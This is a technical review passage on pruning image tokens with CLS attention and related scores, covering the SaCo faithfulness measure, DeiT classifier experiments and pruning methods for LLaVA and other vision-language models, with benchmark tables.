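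### Masked images and the SaCo measure

Replacing deleted pixels with blur instead of zeros matters because neither kind of image looks like the training data. A classifier that was not trained on photographs with a third of their pixels missing may lose confidence because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of which pixels were removed.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) deleted pixels from a photograph of a small bird in the order given by a class-specific map, by raw attention and by random numbers. In all three cases, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, so the test barely distinguished the maps. Across three datasets, random scores did about as well as some advanced methods on the usual deletion measures. The results also depended on the order of removal, as one gradient method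 ranked best on the tests that delete the most important pixels first but worst on the test that deletes them last.

Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), removes one group of pixels at a time and puts it back before removing the next. It has four steps.

1. Rank the pixels by the map, split them into ten equal groups, and add up the map's scores in each group.
2. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, record how far the model's confidence drops, and repeat for every group.
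3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, add the difference between the two scores to a running total. If not, subtract it.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all those differences, ignoring their signs.

SaCo ranges from −1 to 1, and random scores give an average of zero. Suppose there are three groups, with map scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and drops in confidence of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The first group has a higher score than the second but a smaller drop, so this pair contributes −0.3, the difference between their scores with a minus sign. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute 0.5 and 0.2. The contributions sum to 0.4 and their absolute values sum to 1.0, so SaCo is 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4.

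On ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers, Wu and colleagues compared four versions of an attention map.

| Attention map | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 |
| All layers combined | 0.25 |
| Last layer, with gradients | 0.38 |
| All layers, with gradients | 0.46 |

This test is better evidence than the CLIP test that plain attention beats chance, because zero has a clear meaning here. Gradients give a large gain, as they did for CLIP, where combining layers through rollout made little difference. In the wafer results, by contrast, rollout clearly beat last-layer attention, and the gradient-based Grad-CAM did no better than random order. These models are classifiers, though, and high-norm tokens may be more of a problem in CLIP.

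The score for last-layer attention also depends on how finely the test divides the image. It was 0.32 with five groups of pixels, 0.18 with ten and 0.14 with twenty. Attention seems to order large groups better than small ones, which suits a pruning rule that only has to separate the patches to keep from the rest.

SaCo misses the importance of evidence that appears more than once in an image, such as the route number shown twice on the bus. Removing either number alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both look unimportant. A cumulative test eventually removes both and detects their effect. SaCo also still covers parts of the image with flat colour, though only a tenth of the image at a time. Its rankings correlated only weakly with those of the older measures (0.18 to 0.22, against 0.48 among the older measures), so it measures something different. A map that does well on both kinds of test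 is therefore more convincing than one that does well on only one.

Pruning image tokens in a vision-language model avoids the unnatural images made by covering patches with grey squares, because the encoder processes the complete image before any tokens are removed. The language model still receives a shorter sequence than it did in training.

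## Pruning experiments on image classifiers

CLS attention is best suited to image classifiers because they make their predictions from the CLS token, whereas LLaVA's language model never receives it. Most of the basic experiments used DeiT and date from 2022 and 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended them to other models and layers.

### Dropping patches from a trained classifier

Liang and colleagues took a trained DeiT-Small, which gets 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and dropped the patches with the lowest CLS attention at the 4th, 7th and 10th of its 12 layers, without changing anything else. They then trained new networks from scratch with the same pruning applied during training.

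| Keep rate at each step | Patches left at the end (of 196) | Pruning a finished network | Training with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 143 | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| 0.8 | about 100 | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.7 | about 67 | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| 0.6 | about 42 | 76.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.5 | about 25 | 73.8% | 78.4% |

At a keep rate of 0.7, pruning an already trained network removes two thirds of its patches by the 10th layer, which reduces computation by 35% and accuracy by 1.3 points. A keep rate of 0.5 lowers accuracy by another 4.7 points. Adding EViT's fused token, which blends the dropped patches into one, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points when the network was trained with pruning.

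These figures don't show how much the score contributes, since a classifier might be nearly as accurate with any third of the patches. *Rényi Entropy* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares CLS attention with random pruning on a similar network, a ViT-Small with 81.4% accuracy unpruned. Pruned at the same layers with a keep rate of 0.7, it reached 78.9% when CLS attention chose the patches and 77.3% when they were chosen at random, losses of 2.5 and 4.1 points. On the larger ViT-Base (84.5% unpruned), the losses were 1.5 points with CLS attention and 3.5 with random pruning. The score helps, but much of the tolerance for pruning comes from redundancy in the images.

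### What retraining changes

A finished network can't adjust to pruning, so its accuracy depends on whether the patches it would have used are kept. If a network trains with pruning, its early layers, which still have every patch, can learn to pass information to the patches likely to be kept. The CLS token's queries can also change, so that the score ranks the patches differently, and the later layers adapt to short sequences. The last column of the table therefore shows that some network can classify images well from the patches it has learned to keep, but not that the original network relied on those patches.

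Liang and colleagues ran controls that show how much this adjustment can hide. They trained one network that kept the patches with the highest CLS attention, one that kept random patches and one that kept those with the lowest CLS attention.

| Patches kept during training and testing | Keep rate 0.7 | Keep rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CLS attention | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Random | 78.4% | 77.3% |
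| Lowest CLS attention | 76.4% | 75.2% |

The rows are in the order that supporters of the score would predict, and the gap of about one point between the top two is well above the variation between repeated runs. But at a keep rate of 0.5, the network trained on the lowest-scoring patches got 75.2%, more than the finished network got with the highest-scoring ones (73.8%). Some of this accuracy may be due to the fused token. The top row matches the results for the version that has one, so the other runs probably had one too, and in the bottom row it would blend the highest-scoring patches.

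A bad selection of tokens lowers accuracy far more without retraining. *Representation Shift* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) scored each token in an already trained DeiT-Small by how far the feed-forward network moves its vector, then kept either the top or bottom half of the tokens at a given layer. Averaged over the layers tested, accuracy was 78.0% with the top half and 51.7% with the bottom half. This 26-point gap comes from a different score and a single pruning step, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 3.3-point gap between the top and bottom rows above, but retraining probably explains much of the difference between the two gaps.

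A pruned network's accuracy also depends on how long it is trained. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a trained DeiT-Small with a keep rate of 0.7, it reached 79.5% after 30 epochs (passes through the training images) and 79.8% after 100, the same as the unpruned network. When they trained the pruned network from scratch, doubling the training from 300 to 600 epochs raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 81.0%. A claim of "no loss of accuracy" may therefore be based on comparing a pruned network with an unpruned one that had less training.

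### Pruning in the first layer

Pruning earlier saves more computation because more layers run on fewer patches, but CLS attention also fails worst there as a measure of patch importance. Su and colleagues moved the three pruning steps earlier so that the first came in layer 1, left the keep rate at 0.7, and tested the model before and after 30 epochs of fine-tuning.

| Layers that prune | How the patches were chosen | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
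|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | CLS attention | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| 4, 7, 10 | Random | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| 1, 4, 7 | CLS attention | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| 1, 4, 7 | Random | 73.2% | 77.3% |

In the later schedule, CLS attention beats random selection by 1.6 points both before and after fine-tuning. In the earlier one, it is 7.1 points worse than random selection before fine-tuning, which removes almost all of the deficit. The fine-tuned results alone therefore hide how much worse CLS attention was than random selection for the original network in the earlier schedule.

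The failure makes sense because the CLS token starts out the same for every image, so its query in layer 1 is also the same. The weights can only reflect how well each patch's colours and position match a fixed template. Su and colleagues describe the score as unreliable through roughly the first four layers, but their results suggest a narrower problem. When they started pruning in layer 2, CLS attention got 76.3% and random selection got 74.8%.

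Early pruning also lowered accuracy when models were trained from scratch. Liang and colleagues compared schedules with the same total computation, and pruning in layers 1, 5 and 9 gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for layers 4, 7 and 10. Three-step schedules that started anywhere from layer 3 to layer 6 all came within 0.2 points of the standard schedule.

The problem is the early score, because the network can do without many patches from the start if a better score chooses which ones to drop. Liang and colleagues first ran DINO on each image, used the CLS attention from its last layer to choose half the patches, and dropped the rest in layer 1 of their own network, which still reached 78.7% accuracy. This doesn't save computation, since the two networks together need 6.8 billion operations and an unpruned DeiT-Small needs 4.6 billion.

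Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, reached a similar conclusion by removing patches. For each ImageNet photograph, they kept only random square regions covering about 10% of the patches and ran the rest of the network on those, repeating this 1,000 times at each of four depths. A patch's impact is the network's average confidence in its original answer when the patch was present, minus the average when it was absent. In DeiT-Base, the rankings at different depths had an average rank correlation of 0.83, and most of the impact fell inside the box around the object. The correlation is a best-case figure because they reused the same random regions at every depth. Still, the patches that matter early are largely the ones that matter late, and CLS attention in layer 1 doesn't yet identify them.

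Newer scores tend to compare most favorably with CLS attention in these early layers. Choi and colleagues dropped 20% of the tokens at each of layers 1, 4 and 7 of trained DeiT models.

| Model | CLS attention | Representation shift |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 72.1% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Base | 76.9% | 79.6% |

For DeiT-Small, either version needs 3.0 billion operations. Liang and colleagues' plain CLS rule needs the same number when it keeps 70% of patches at layers 4, 7 and 10, and it reaches 78.5% accuracy without retraining. So at equal computation, moving CLS pruning three layers later gained slightly more than replacing the score did. Representation shift does have the practical advantage of working with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention that never builds the attention matrix. Methods that read their scores from that matrix have to give up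 the speed. On DeiT-Small, FlashAttention alone raised throughput from 2,308 to 3,552 images per second without pruning. Computing just the CLS row separately would take little extra computation, though Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

### Ten methods on four datasets

Haurum and colleagues compared ten methods for reducing tokens in one codebase, with one training procedure, on three sizes of DeiT. They fine-tuned every network with its reduction method in place, so their results are comparable to the retrained figures above, not the figures without retraining. ImageNet images usually show one object near the centre. NABirds images are labelled with one of 555 kinds of bird, and COCO and NUS-WIDE images contain several labelled things each. The study measured accuracy on the first two datasets and mean average precision, which also runs from 0 to 100, on the other two.

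At keep rates from 50% to 90%, Top-K, the plain CLS rule, was the best method 36% of the time and among the best three 83% of the time. This contradicts Fayyaz and colleagues' earlier results for their sampling method, ATS, which did well on NUS-WIDE and was average elsewhere, although it kept fewer patches than the others. DynamicViT, which trains a small extra network to predict which patches to keep, did about as well as Top-K at high keep rates, but its accuracy fell sharply at low ones. At a 25% keep rate on ImageNet, DeiT-Small's accuracy was 60.3% with DynamicViT and 72.9% with Top-K.

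Haurum and colleagues also tested fixed patterns that keep the patches nearest the centre, whatever the image contains. The table gives DeiT-Small's results at a keep rate of 25%, including the best of the three centre patterns for each dataset.

| | ImageNet | NABirds | COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 79.9 | 80.6 | 78.1 | 63.2 |
| Top-K | 72.9 | 76.3 | 70.1 | 59.3 |
| Top-K with a fused token (EViT) | 74.2 | 76.7 | 71.3 | 59.7 |
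| Centre of the image | 70.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| Merging by clustering (DPC-KNN) | 75.0 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 60.8 |

On ImageNet, CLS attention is only 2.3 points better than a fixed centre pattern. Much of what a classifier needs there is in the middle of the frame, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. On NABirds the gap is 12 points, since telling two sparrows apart may depend on a wing bar or beak colour, which can be anywhere in the image. NABirds is therefore much better evidence than ImageNet that CLS attention finds useful patches. The comparison doesn't include a random choice of patches, which may do better than a centre pattern on images with several objects.

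The merging method DPC-KNN, which groups similar tokens and averages each group, beat Top-K on three of the four datasets at 25%. ToMe, which averages pairs of similar tokens, also beat Top-K on ImageNet at 50% (78.3% against 77.8%). On NABirds both merging methods fell well behind Top-K, probably because averaging blurs the small details that separate the species. The advantage of merging also depended on network size. With DeiT-Base at 25% on ImageNet, DPC-KNN scored 69.4%, below Top-K (73.6%) and EViT (75.3%).

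At a keep rate of 25%, the CLS token attends to all 196 patches in the first four layers, 49 in the next three, 12 in the three after that and 3 in the last two. By the last two layers, it has already collected most of the information needed for classification, so the 72.9% accuracy is not that of a classifier given only three patches.

### Received attention as the score

The classifier experiments also directly compare CLS attention with received attention, the substitute for encoders that have no CLS token. When Liang and colleagues trained EViT with each score, the results differed by no more than 0.1 points at keep rates of 0.5 and 0.7, although retraining could have hidden a difference between the scores.

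Bonnaerens and Dambre (2023), in *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers*, ran a cleaner test. Their method gives each layer of a trained DeiT-Small its own threshold and drops every patch that scores below it. One epoch of training adjusts only the thresholds, so the network's own weights can't adapt to the patches that remain. Received attention did slightly better than CLS attention overall, but not significantly. Both reached 78.2% accuracy with 2.7 billion operations and 79.2% with 3.1 billion, so the difference must come from the smallest budget, 2.3 billion.

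The rule for how many patches to drop mattered more than the choice of score. With received attention as the score and 2.3 billion operations, dropping a fixed 16 patches per layer gave 74.8% accuracy, and learned thresholds gave 76.5%. Merging 16 tokens per layer instead of dropping them gave 78.1% without any training. The best result, 78.6%, came from combining merging and pruning with learned thresholds, which led to merging mostly in the early layers and pruning mostly in the late ones.

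Su and colleagues use a variant of received attention that gives extra credit for a few strong votes. With Aᵢⱼ for the weight that token i puts on patch j, the score is

Sⱼ = (A₁ⱼⁿ + A₂ⱼⁿ + …)^(1/n)

For n = 1, the score is the sum of the attention a patch receives, which ranks patches as the average does. A larger n favors patches that get strong attention from a few tokens. Suppose patch 1 gets 0.10 from each of four tokens, while patch 2 gets 0.30 from one token and nothing from the others. Patch 1 scores higher with n = 1 (0.40 against 0.30) but lower with n = 2 (0.20 against 0.30). Su and colleagues derive the rule from Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The derivation is loose because a column of the attention matrix doesn't add up to 1, so the score also rises with the total attention a patch receives. In the standard schedule, the new score beat CLS attention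 by 0.1 points, which is a tie. With the first pruning step in layer 1, the new score got 75.0% before fine-tuning, ahead of both random selection and CLS attention.

### What carries over to vision-language models

The ranking carries over to LLaVA in a weak form. Outside the first layer, at moderate keep rates, keeping the patches with high CLS attention gives a classifier one or two points more accuracy than keeping random patches. The accuracies of retrained classifiers carry over much less, because most pruning methods for LLaVA leave the model's weights unchanged. The comparable figures are those for classifiers pruned without retraining, whose accuracy drops much faster as patches are removed.

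The sizes of the losses don't carry over to LLaVA either, because a pruned classifier keeps its CLS token, which holds a summary of the patches dropped earlier. Wyatt and colleagues tested how much this matters in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, by keeping 10% of the patches after six layers and basing the prediction on the average of those patches. The prediction stayed the same 49% of the time if the CLS token and registers continued through the remaining layers, and 4% if they didn't. LLaVA's language model has no such summary, apart from whatever the encoder has already written into the remaining patches.

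Its questions are also more varied than a list of 1,000 categories. *Putting Registers to Work* (2026), which covers pruning across several tasks, notes that the same token budget may preserve more useful information for some tasks than for others. *Are All Tokens Necessary for Visual Place Recognition?* (2026), a study of recognizing places from photographs, found that losing half the tokens hurt a CLIP encoder more than DINOv2, especially on hard datasets. Even within classification, CLIP's CLS attention generalizes unevenly. Su and colleagues pruned a Base-size CLIP model at layers 4, 7 and 10 with TCA, an existing method that relies on CLS attention, then replaced its score with their own. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two did about equally well (65.5% and 65.3%). On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy was 77.6% without pruning, 66.0%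 with CLS attention and 72.1% with the new score.

The first-layer failure doesn't affect methods that take their score from CLIP's second-to-last layer, but it could affect HiRED, which uses first-layer CLS attention to divide its budget among image tiles. A small DeiT probably has few of the high-norm background tokens that distort CLIP's late layers, so the classifier results may overstate how well the score works in those layers.

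For encoders without a CLS token, pruning between layers carries an extra risk. Of the eight models Wyatt and colleagues tested, only SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, had patch rankings that changed with depth (an average correlation of 0.28, against 0.75 to 0.91 for the others). With 10% of its patches left after six layers, its prediction stayed the same only 9% of the time. Always keeping the five patch tokens with the longest vectors raised this to 37%, while keeping five random ones raised it to 12%. SigLIP 2 seems to store its summary of the image in those few tokens, whereas other models can store theirs in the CLS token or registers. Pruning at the encoder's output avoids this particular failure.

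## Pruning experiments on vision-language models

In LLaVA, the image encoder's scores determine which patches a separate language model receives, and most pruning methods retrain neither network. The argument for using CLS attention in this setting began with criticism of text-to-image attention, the competing measure.

### CLS attention against the language model's attention

FastV, an early pruning method for vision-language models, passes every patch token through the first two layers of the language model, ranks the tokens by the attention they receive there and drops the lowest. Zhang and colleagues developed FasterVLM, and later VisPruner, after investigating why this works badly when few tokens remain. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-and-text examples and found that the attention each of the 576 patch positions received after layer 2 rose steadily along the sequence. The language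 model receives the patches row by row from the top of the image, so patches near the bottom get more attention, and keeping the highest-scoring patches mostly keeps the lower half.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift of attention towards the bottom rows to two features of the language model. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the position encoding favours nearby ones. The question follows the image, so the bottom rows are the closest to it. Zhang and colleagues also kept one quarter of the sequence at a time and found that, in the early layers, the last quarter got the most attention but the two middle quarters gave better answers. CLS attention instead leans towards the centre of the image, which probably helps for the same reason that a fixed centre pattern did well on ImageNet.

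Text-to-image attention is also less concentrated than CLS attention. The top 20% of patches get a little over 60% of the attention from the last input token, compared with about 80% of CLS attention. But CLS attention also falls on the background. In Zhang and colleagues' example photograph of an aeroplane, it peaks on the runway and the sky as well as on the nose and tail.

Pruning results are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings on four benchmarks: GQA, TextVQA, POPE and MME (yes/no questions on a range of visual skills). CLS attention did best on all four. Attention from the last input token was sometimes worse than a random choice, and correcting it for position didn't make it competitive. The FasterVLM experiments include exact figures for a similar comparison that kept 58 of 576 tokens.

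| How the 58 tokens were chosen | TextVQA | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 58.2 | 85.9 | 1,506 |
| CLS attention, before the language model (FasterVLM) | 55.3 | 75.9 | 1,349 |
| CLS attention, after layer 2 of the language model | 55.2 | 73.5 | 1,338 |
| Language model's attention, after layer 2 (FastV) | 54.8 | 57.3 | 1,210 |
| Random, before the language model | 48.5 | 74.8 | 1,227 |

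On GQA, FasterVLM scored 54.9 and FastV 51.2, compared with 61.9 without pruning. The methods in the two middle rows of the comparison prune at the same point and differ only in how they score patches. The one that uses CLS attention is 16 points ahead on POPE, but the two nearly tie on TextVQA, where both beat random selection by more than six points.

The gap also depends on how much the methods prune. The next figures are average retention over ten benchmarks.

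| Tokens kept | FastV | FasterVLM |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | 99.3% | 100.1% |
| 144 | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| 58 | 88.0% | 94.2% |
| 29 | 74.9% | 89.4% |

The choice of score makes little difference when half the tokens are kept. At 58 tokens, the gap was smaller on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, with 90.3% for FastV and 93.7% for FasterVLM.

These experiments test the language model's attention only where FastV measures it. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the attention that patches get from text tokens and from other patches. The drift towards the bottom of the image was strong and consistent in patch-to-patch attention. It was much weaker in text-to-image attention, which also varied a lot between images. FastV averages the two, so its scores include the patch-to-patch drift.

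They then took the scores from one layer at a time, used them to drop 90% of the patches at layer 2, and measured the result on five benchmarks. Text-to-image attention from layer 8 onwards kept more than 95% of the full benchmark score, though it got worse again in the deepest layers. So text-to-image attention can be a good measure of patch importance if it comes from the middle of the language model. But the model has to process all 576 tokens through a quarter or more of its 32 layers to compute it, which loses much of the saving, whereas CLS attention is available before the language model starts.

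### How much VisPruner owes to CLS attention

Half of the patches VisPruner keeps are those with the highest CLS attention, and the other half are chosen to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues varied that split on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 64 tokens. The average below also includes VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about everyday photographs.

| Share of the budget chosen by CLS attention | GQA | TextVQA | MME | Average |
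|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 53.5 | 1,324 | 62.1 |
| Half | 55.4 | 55.8 | 1,370 | 63.1 |
| All | 55.0 | 55.3 | 1,356 | 62.7 |

All the scores fall within one point of each other. Selecting patches for diversity alone does better than CLS attention on GQA, whose questions cover the objects in a scene and the relations between them. CLS attention does better on TextVQA, presumably because signs and labels stand out.

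The conference slides by Zhang and colleagues show a larger gain from the second half of the budget than the split experiment does. On TextVQA, the slides give 53.5 for CLS attention alone and 55.8 for the full method, whereas the split experiment gives 55.3 for CLS attention alone. The smaller gain is more believable, because another group's table also gives FasterVLM 55.3 at 64 tokens. On POPE the gain is larger, from 76.8 to 80.4.

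On GQA, the two selections differed most on questions about the scene as a whole, such as the weather or the kind of place. Scores on these questions fell from 63.7 without pruning to 59.2 when CLS attention chose all 64 patches, and to 61.2 with the mixed selection. On questions about objects, attributes, categories and relations, the two selections were within 0.7 points of each other. Both lost the most on questions about attributes and categories, roughly eight points on each, so neither reliably keeps the detail that those answers need.

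### Retention on nine benchmarks

Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, put the main methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B in one table, along with their own method, CoRePruner. Two of the rivals don't rely on CLS attention. DivPrune picks a set of tokens whose closest members are as far apart as possible, and it ignores both attention and the question. CDPruner uses a determinant to reward sets that are both varied and relevant to the question. Song and colleagues write the same kind of rule as

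Lᵢⱼ = rᵢ × κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) × rⱼ

where rᵢ is the relevance of patch i to the question and κ is the similarity between two patch tokens. The method looks for the set whose part of the matrix L has the largest determinant. For two patches with similarity s, and with κ equal to 1 for a patch and itself, the determinant is r₁²r₂²(1 − s²). Two fully relevant patches with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19. If the second patch is only half as relevant but has a similarity of 0.1 to the first, the pair scores 0.25, so the less relevant patch wins.

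| Method | Basis of the selection | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRePruner | Relevance and diversity, then attention | 99.3% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| VisPruner | CLS attention, then diversity | 98.6% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| CDPruner | Relevance and diversity | 98.3% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| VisionZip | CLS attention, then clustering | 97.4% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| DivPrune | Diversity | 96.6% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
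| FastV | Attention in the language model | 84.2% | 72.4% | – |

At 128 tokens, VisPruner is slightly ahead of CDPruner and two points ahead of DivPrune. At 32 tokens, CDPruner leads VisPruner by more than three points, and DivPrune, which uses no importance score, matches VisPruner. CLS attention seems to identify the best hundred or so patches well but the best thirty poorly. This fits the evidence on high-norm background tokens, which take up a larger share of a small budget. CoRePruner does best when attention selects roughly 30% of its tokens, and it favours patches whose attention stays steady when the image changes slightly.

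The average hides large differences between benchmarks. These are the scores behind the 32-token column for three of the methods.

| Benchmark | What it asks | No pruning | VisionZip | DivPrune | CDPruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Open questions about everyday photographs | 78.5 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| GQA | Questions generated from annotated scenes, about objects, attributes and relations | 61.9 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
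| TextVQA | Questions about writing on signs, billboards and packaging | 58.2 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | 85.9 | 68.7 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MME | Yes/no questions on existence, counting, position, colour, posters, landmarks and so on | 1,506.5 | 1,251.2 | 1,284.9 | 1,373.0 |
| MMBench, English | Multiple-choice questions on 20 perception and reasoning tasks | 64.7 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
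| MMBench, Chinese | The same kind of test in Chinese | 58.1 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine several skills, marked by a language model | 31.1 | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| ScienceQA | Multiple-choice school science questions with a picture | 69.5 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

(MME here counts only the perception tasks. The full score, which some other papers use, is 1,862 for the same model.)

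VisionZip's worst result is on POPE, where its score falls from 85.9 without pruning to 83.2 with 128 tokens, 77.0 with 64 and 68.7 with 32. POPE asks about objects that may be small or off to one side, and once their patches are gone the model has little visual evidence for a "yes". Zhang and colleagues' VisPruner has the same weakness, scoring 72.7 at 32 tokens. With POPE left out of the average, VisPruner is about a point ahead of DivPrune at 32 tokens instead of slightly behind. The collapse of the CLS-based methods at small budgets therefore comes partly from one kind of question.

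CDPruner beats the unpruned model on POPE. POPE's questions name the object, so a method that uses the question to select patches has an obvious advantage. CLIP's similarity between patch and question is an awkward measure of relevance, though, because it is often higher on the background than on the object the question names. For LLaVA, Song and colleagues therefore reverse its sign.

The pattern is the opposite on TextVQA. At 128 tokens, VisPruner scores 57.0 and VisionZip 56.8, ahead of CDPruner (56.2) and DivPrune (55.9), and at 32 tokens all four are within a point. ScienceQA scores barely change under any of the four methods, but this is evidence about pruning only to the extent that the questions require the image.

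Small differences in retention mean very little. MM-Vet has only 218 questions but counts for a ninth of the average, and VisPruner scores higher on it at 128 tokens than the unpruned model does (33.7 against 31.1). This accounts for more than half of VisPruner's two-point lead over DivPrune. The papers also average over different sets of benchmarks, so VisionZip's retention at 128 tokens is 96.3% in Takezoe and colleagues' comparison, 97.4% in Song and colleagues' and 98.4% in the VisPruner slides, although its scores on the shared benchmarks are nearly all the same.

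FastV's results differ by much more. It retains 72.4% with 64 tokens here, but retained 88.0% with 58 in the FasterVLM experiments. The two figures probably come from different implementations. CLS attention outperforms FastV in both sets of experiments, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### Four scores inside one method

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPruner*, ran a more controlled comparison, in which they changed the importance score and left the rest of the method alone. ACPruner gives each patch j a weight wⱼ, which for LLaVA is 60% CLS attention and 40% similarity to the nouns in the question. It also measures how well patch i "covers" patch j by cᵢⱼ, the attention that i pays to j, averaged over all encoder layers and heads. It then looks for the set S that maximizes

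Σ wⱼ × (largest cᵢⱼ among the patches i in S), summed over all patches j

Suppose three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Patch 1 covers patches 1, 2 and 3 by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, patch 2 covers them by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and patch 3 by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A top-2 rule keeps patches 1 and 2, which together score 0.44. Patches 1 and 3 score 0.55, because patch 1 already covers most of what patch 2 would add. Finding the exact best set is too slow for real images, so ACPruner adds one patch at a time, always the one that raises the score most.

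The researchers replaced the CLS part of the weight with other scores and measured retention at 128 tokens across five benchmarks. In the third row, the weight consists only of the similarity to the question's nouns.

| Score for the image part of the weight | TextVQA | MME | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention | 57.6 | 1,812 | 98.9% |
| Received attention | 57.1 | 1,780 | 98.0% |
| None | 54.6 | 1,715 | 96.5% |
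| Length of the patch token | 53.9 | 1,707 | 96.1% |
| Similarity to the average patch token | 48.8 | 1,665 | 93.8% |

Using CLS attention adds 2.4 points over using no image score, and almost all of the gain is on TextVQA and MME. GQA, POPE and ScienceQA changed by less than a point whichever score was used. Ranking by vector length is slightly worse than using no image score, which is expected if the longest tokens lie mostly on plain background. The differences would probably be larger in a plain top-k method, because here the score only adjusts the weights in a selection that also uses coverage and the question.

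The choice of layer may explain CLS attention's 0.9-point advantage over received attention as well as the choice of score does. Li and colleagues took CLS attention from the second-to-last layer but averaged received attention over all 24 layers. When they averaged CLS attention over all layers too, retention fell to 97.6%, a little below received attention. Among single layers, CLS attention did best in the second-to-last (98.9%) and the last (98.4%), and reached 97.0% in the 10th and 11th. *CAR* had found a middle layer better for LLaVA-1.5, but it tested grounding and used a different score and rule for choosing patches.

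The coverage step also matters. A plain top-k selection with the same combined weights retained 95.5%, compared with 98.9% for the full method.

### CLS attention on the foreground only

Takezoe and colleagues tested whether background patches hurt the score. They marked the areas of each image that contain objects, using a segmentation program with fixed lists of common foreground and background categories. They then pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways: by CLS attention over the whole image, by CLS attention within the foreground, and by random choice within the foreground.

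Restricting CLS attention to the foreground gave better results throughout, especially at small budgets. Choosing foreground patches at random did about as well as CLS attention over the whole image, so knowing only where the objects are is enough to roughly match the plain score. But CLS attention within the foreground beat the random foreground choice, so the score does contain useful information about which parts of the objects to keep. Its errors are mainly in ranking background patches against foreground ones, which agrees with the gains *SinkPruner* got by removing the high-norm tokens.

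Most of the benchmark questions are about objects, which gives a foreground mask a built-in advantage. It would do less well on questions about weather or setting. The test also needs a separate segmentation model, so it isn't a practical pruning method in itself.

LearnPruner instead trains a small network of about 530,000 parameters to predict which patches to keep. Training uses a tenth of LLaVA's instruction data and leaves the vision-language model frozen. With 64 tokens, Takezoe and colleagues report retention of 94.6% when CLS attention makes the first selection and 96.1% when the trained network does. The 1.5-point gap is a rough estimate of how much a better score computed from the image alone could still improve retention.

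Adding a second pruning step in the middle of the language model, based on text-to-image attention, raised retention to 96.9%. However, the token budget is an average over the language model's layers. LearnPruner keeps three times as many tokens before layer 12 as after it, so with a budget of 64 the language model starts with about 110 tokens, whereas methods that prune once start with only 64.

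### Encoders without a CLS token

Zhang and colleagues also applied VisPruner to two models whose encoders have no CLS token, scoring each patch by the attention it received. LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP and normally passes 729 patch tokens to the language model, while Qwen2.5-VL passed 1,296 in this test. The benchmarks were AI2D (questions about diagrams), ChartQA, MME and MMStar.

| | AI2D | ChartQA | MME | MMStar |
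|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 729 tokens | 80.7 | 60.5 | 1,966 | 58.9 |
| FastV, 128 tokens | 69.8 | 17.4 | 1,397 | 43.9 |
| VisPruner, 128 tokens | 74.6 | 42.8 | 1,910 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 1,296 tokens | 84.4 | 85.9 | 2,315 | 63.8 |
| FastV, 256 tokens | 77.7 | 52.0 | 2,109 | 53.5 |
| VisPruner, 256 tokens | 79.2 | 59.1 | 2,174 | 56.8 |

VisPruner outperforms FastV in every comparison, but it loses about 30% of the score on ChartQA in both models. Charts have small labels and thin lines spread over most of their area, so 256 patches may not be enough, whichever ones are kept. In Qwen2.5-VL, selecting patches only by diversity scored 58.8 on ChartQA, compared with 54.7 for selecting only by received attention. Received attention did better on the other three benchmarks.

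Li and colleagues' results also suggest that received attention is a weaker basis for pruning than CLS attention. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, VisionZip and DivPrune were within half a point of each other at every token budget. On Qwen2.5-VL, with one token in nine kept, VisionZip retained 87.2% and DivPrune 90.1%. The gap was wider on video questions with LLaVA-OneVision, where VisionZip retained 82.8% and DivPrune 97.4% when both dropped 85% of the tokens. Video adds a separate problem, however, because the same striking object can fill the selection in frame after frame. ACPruner also worked best on Qwen2.5-VL when received attention made up only 20% of each patch's weight, whereas on LLaVA-1.5 the best share for CLS attention was 60%.

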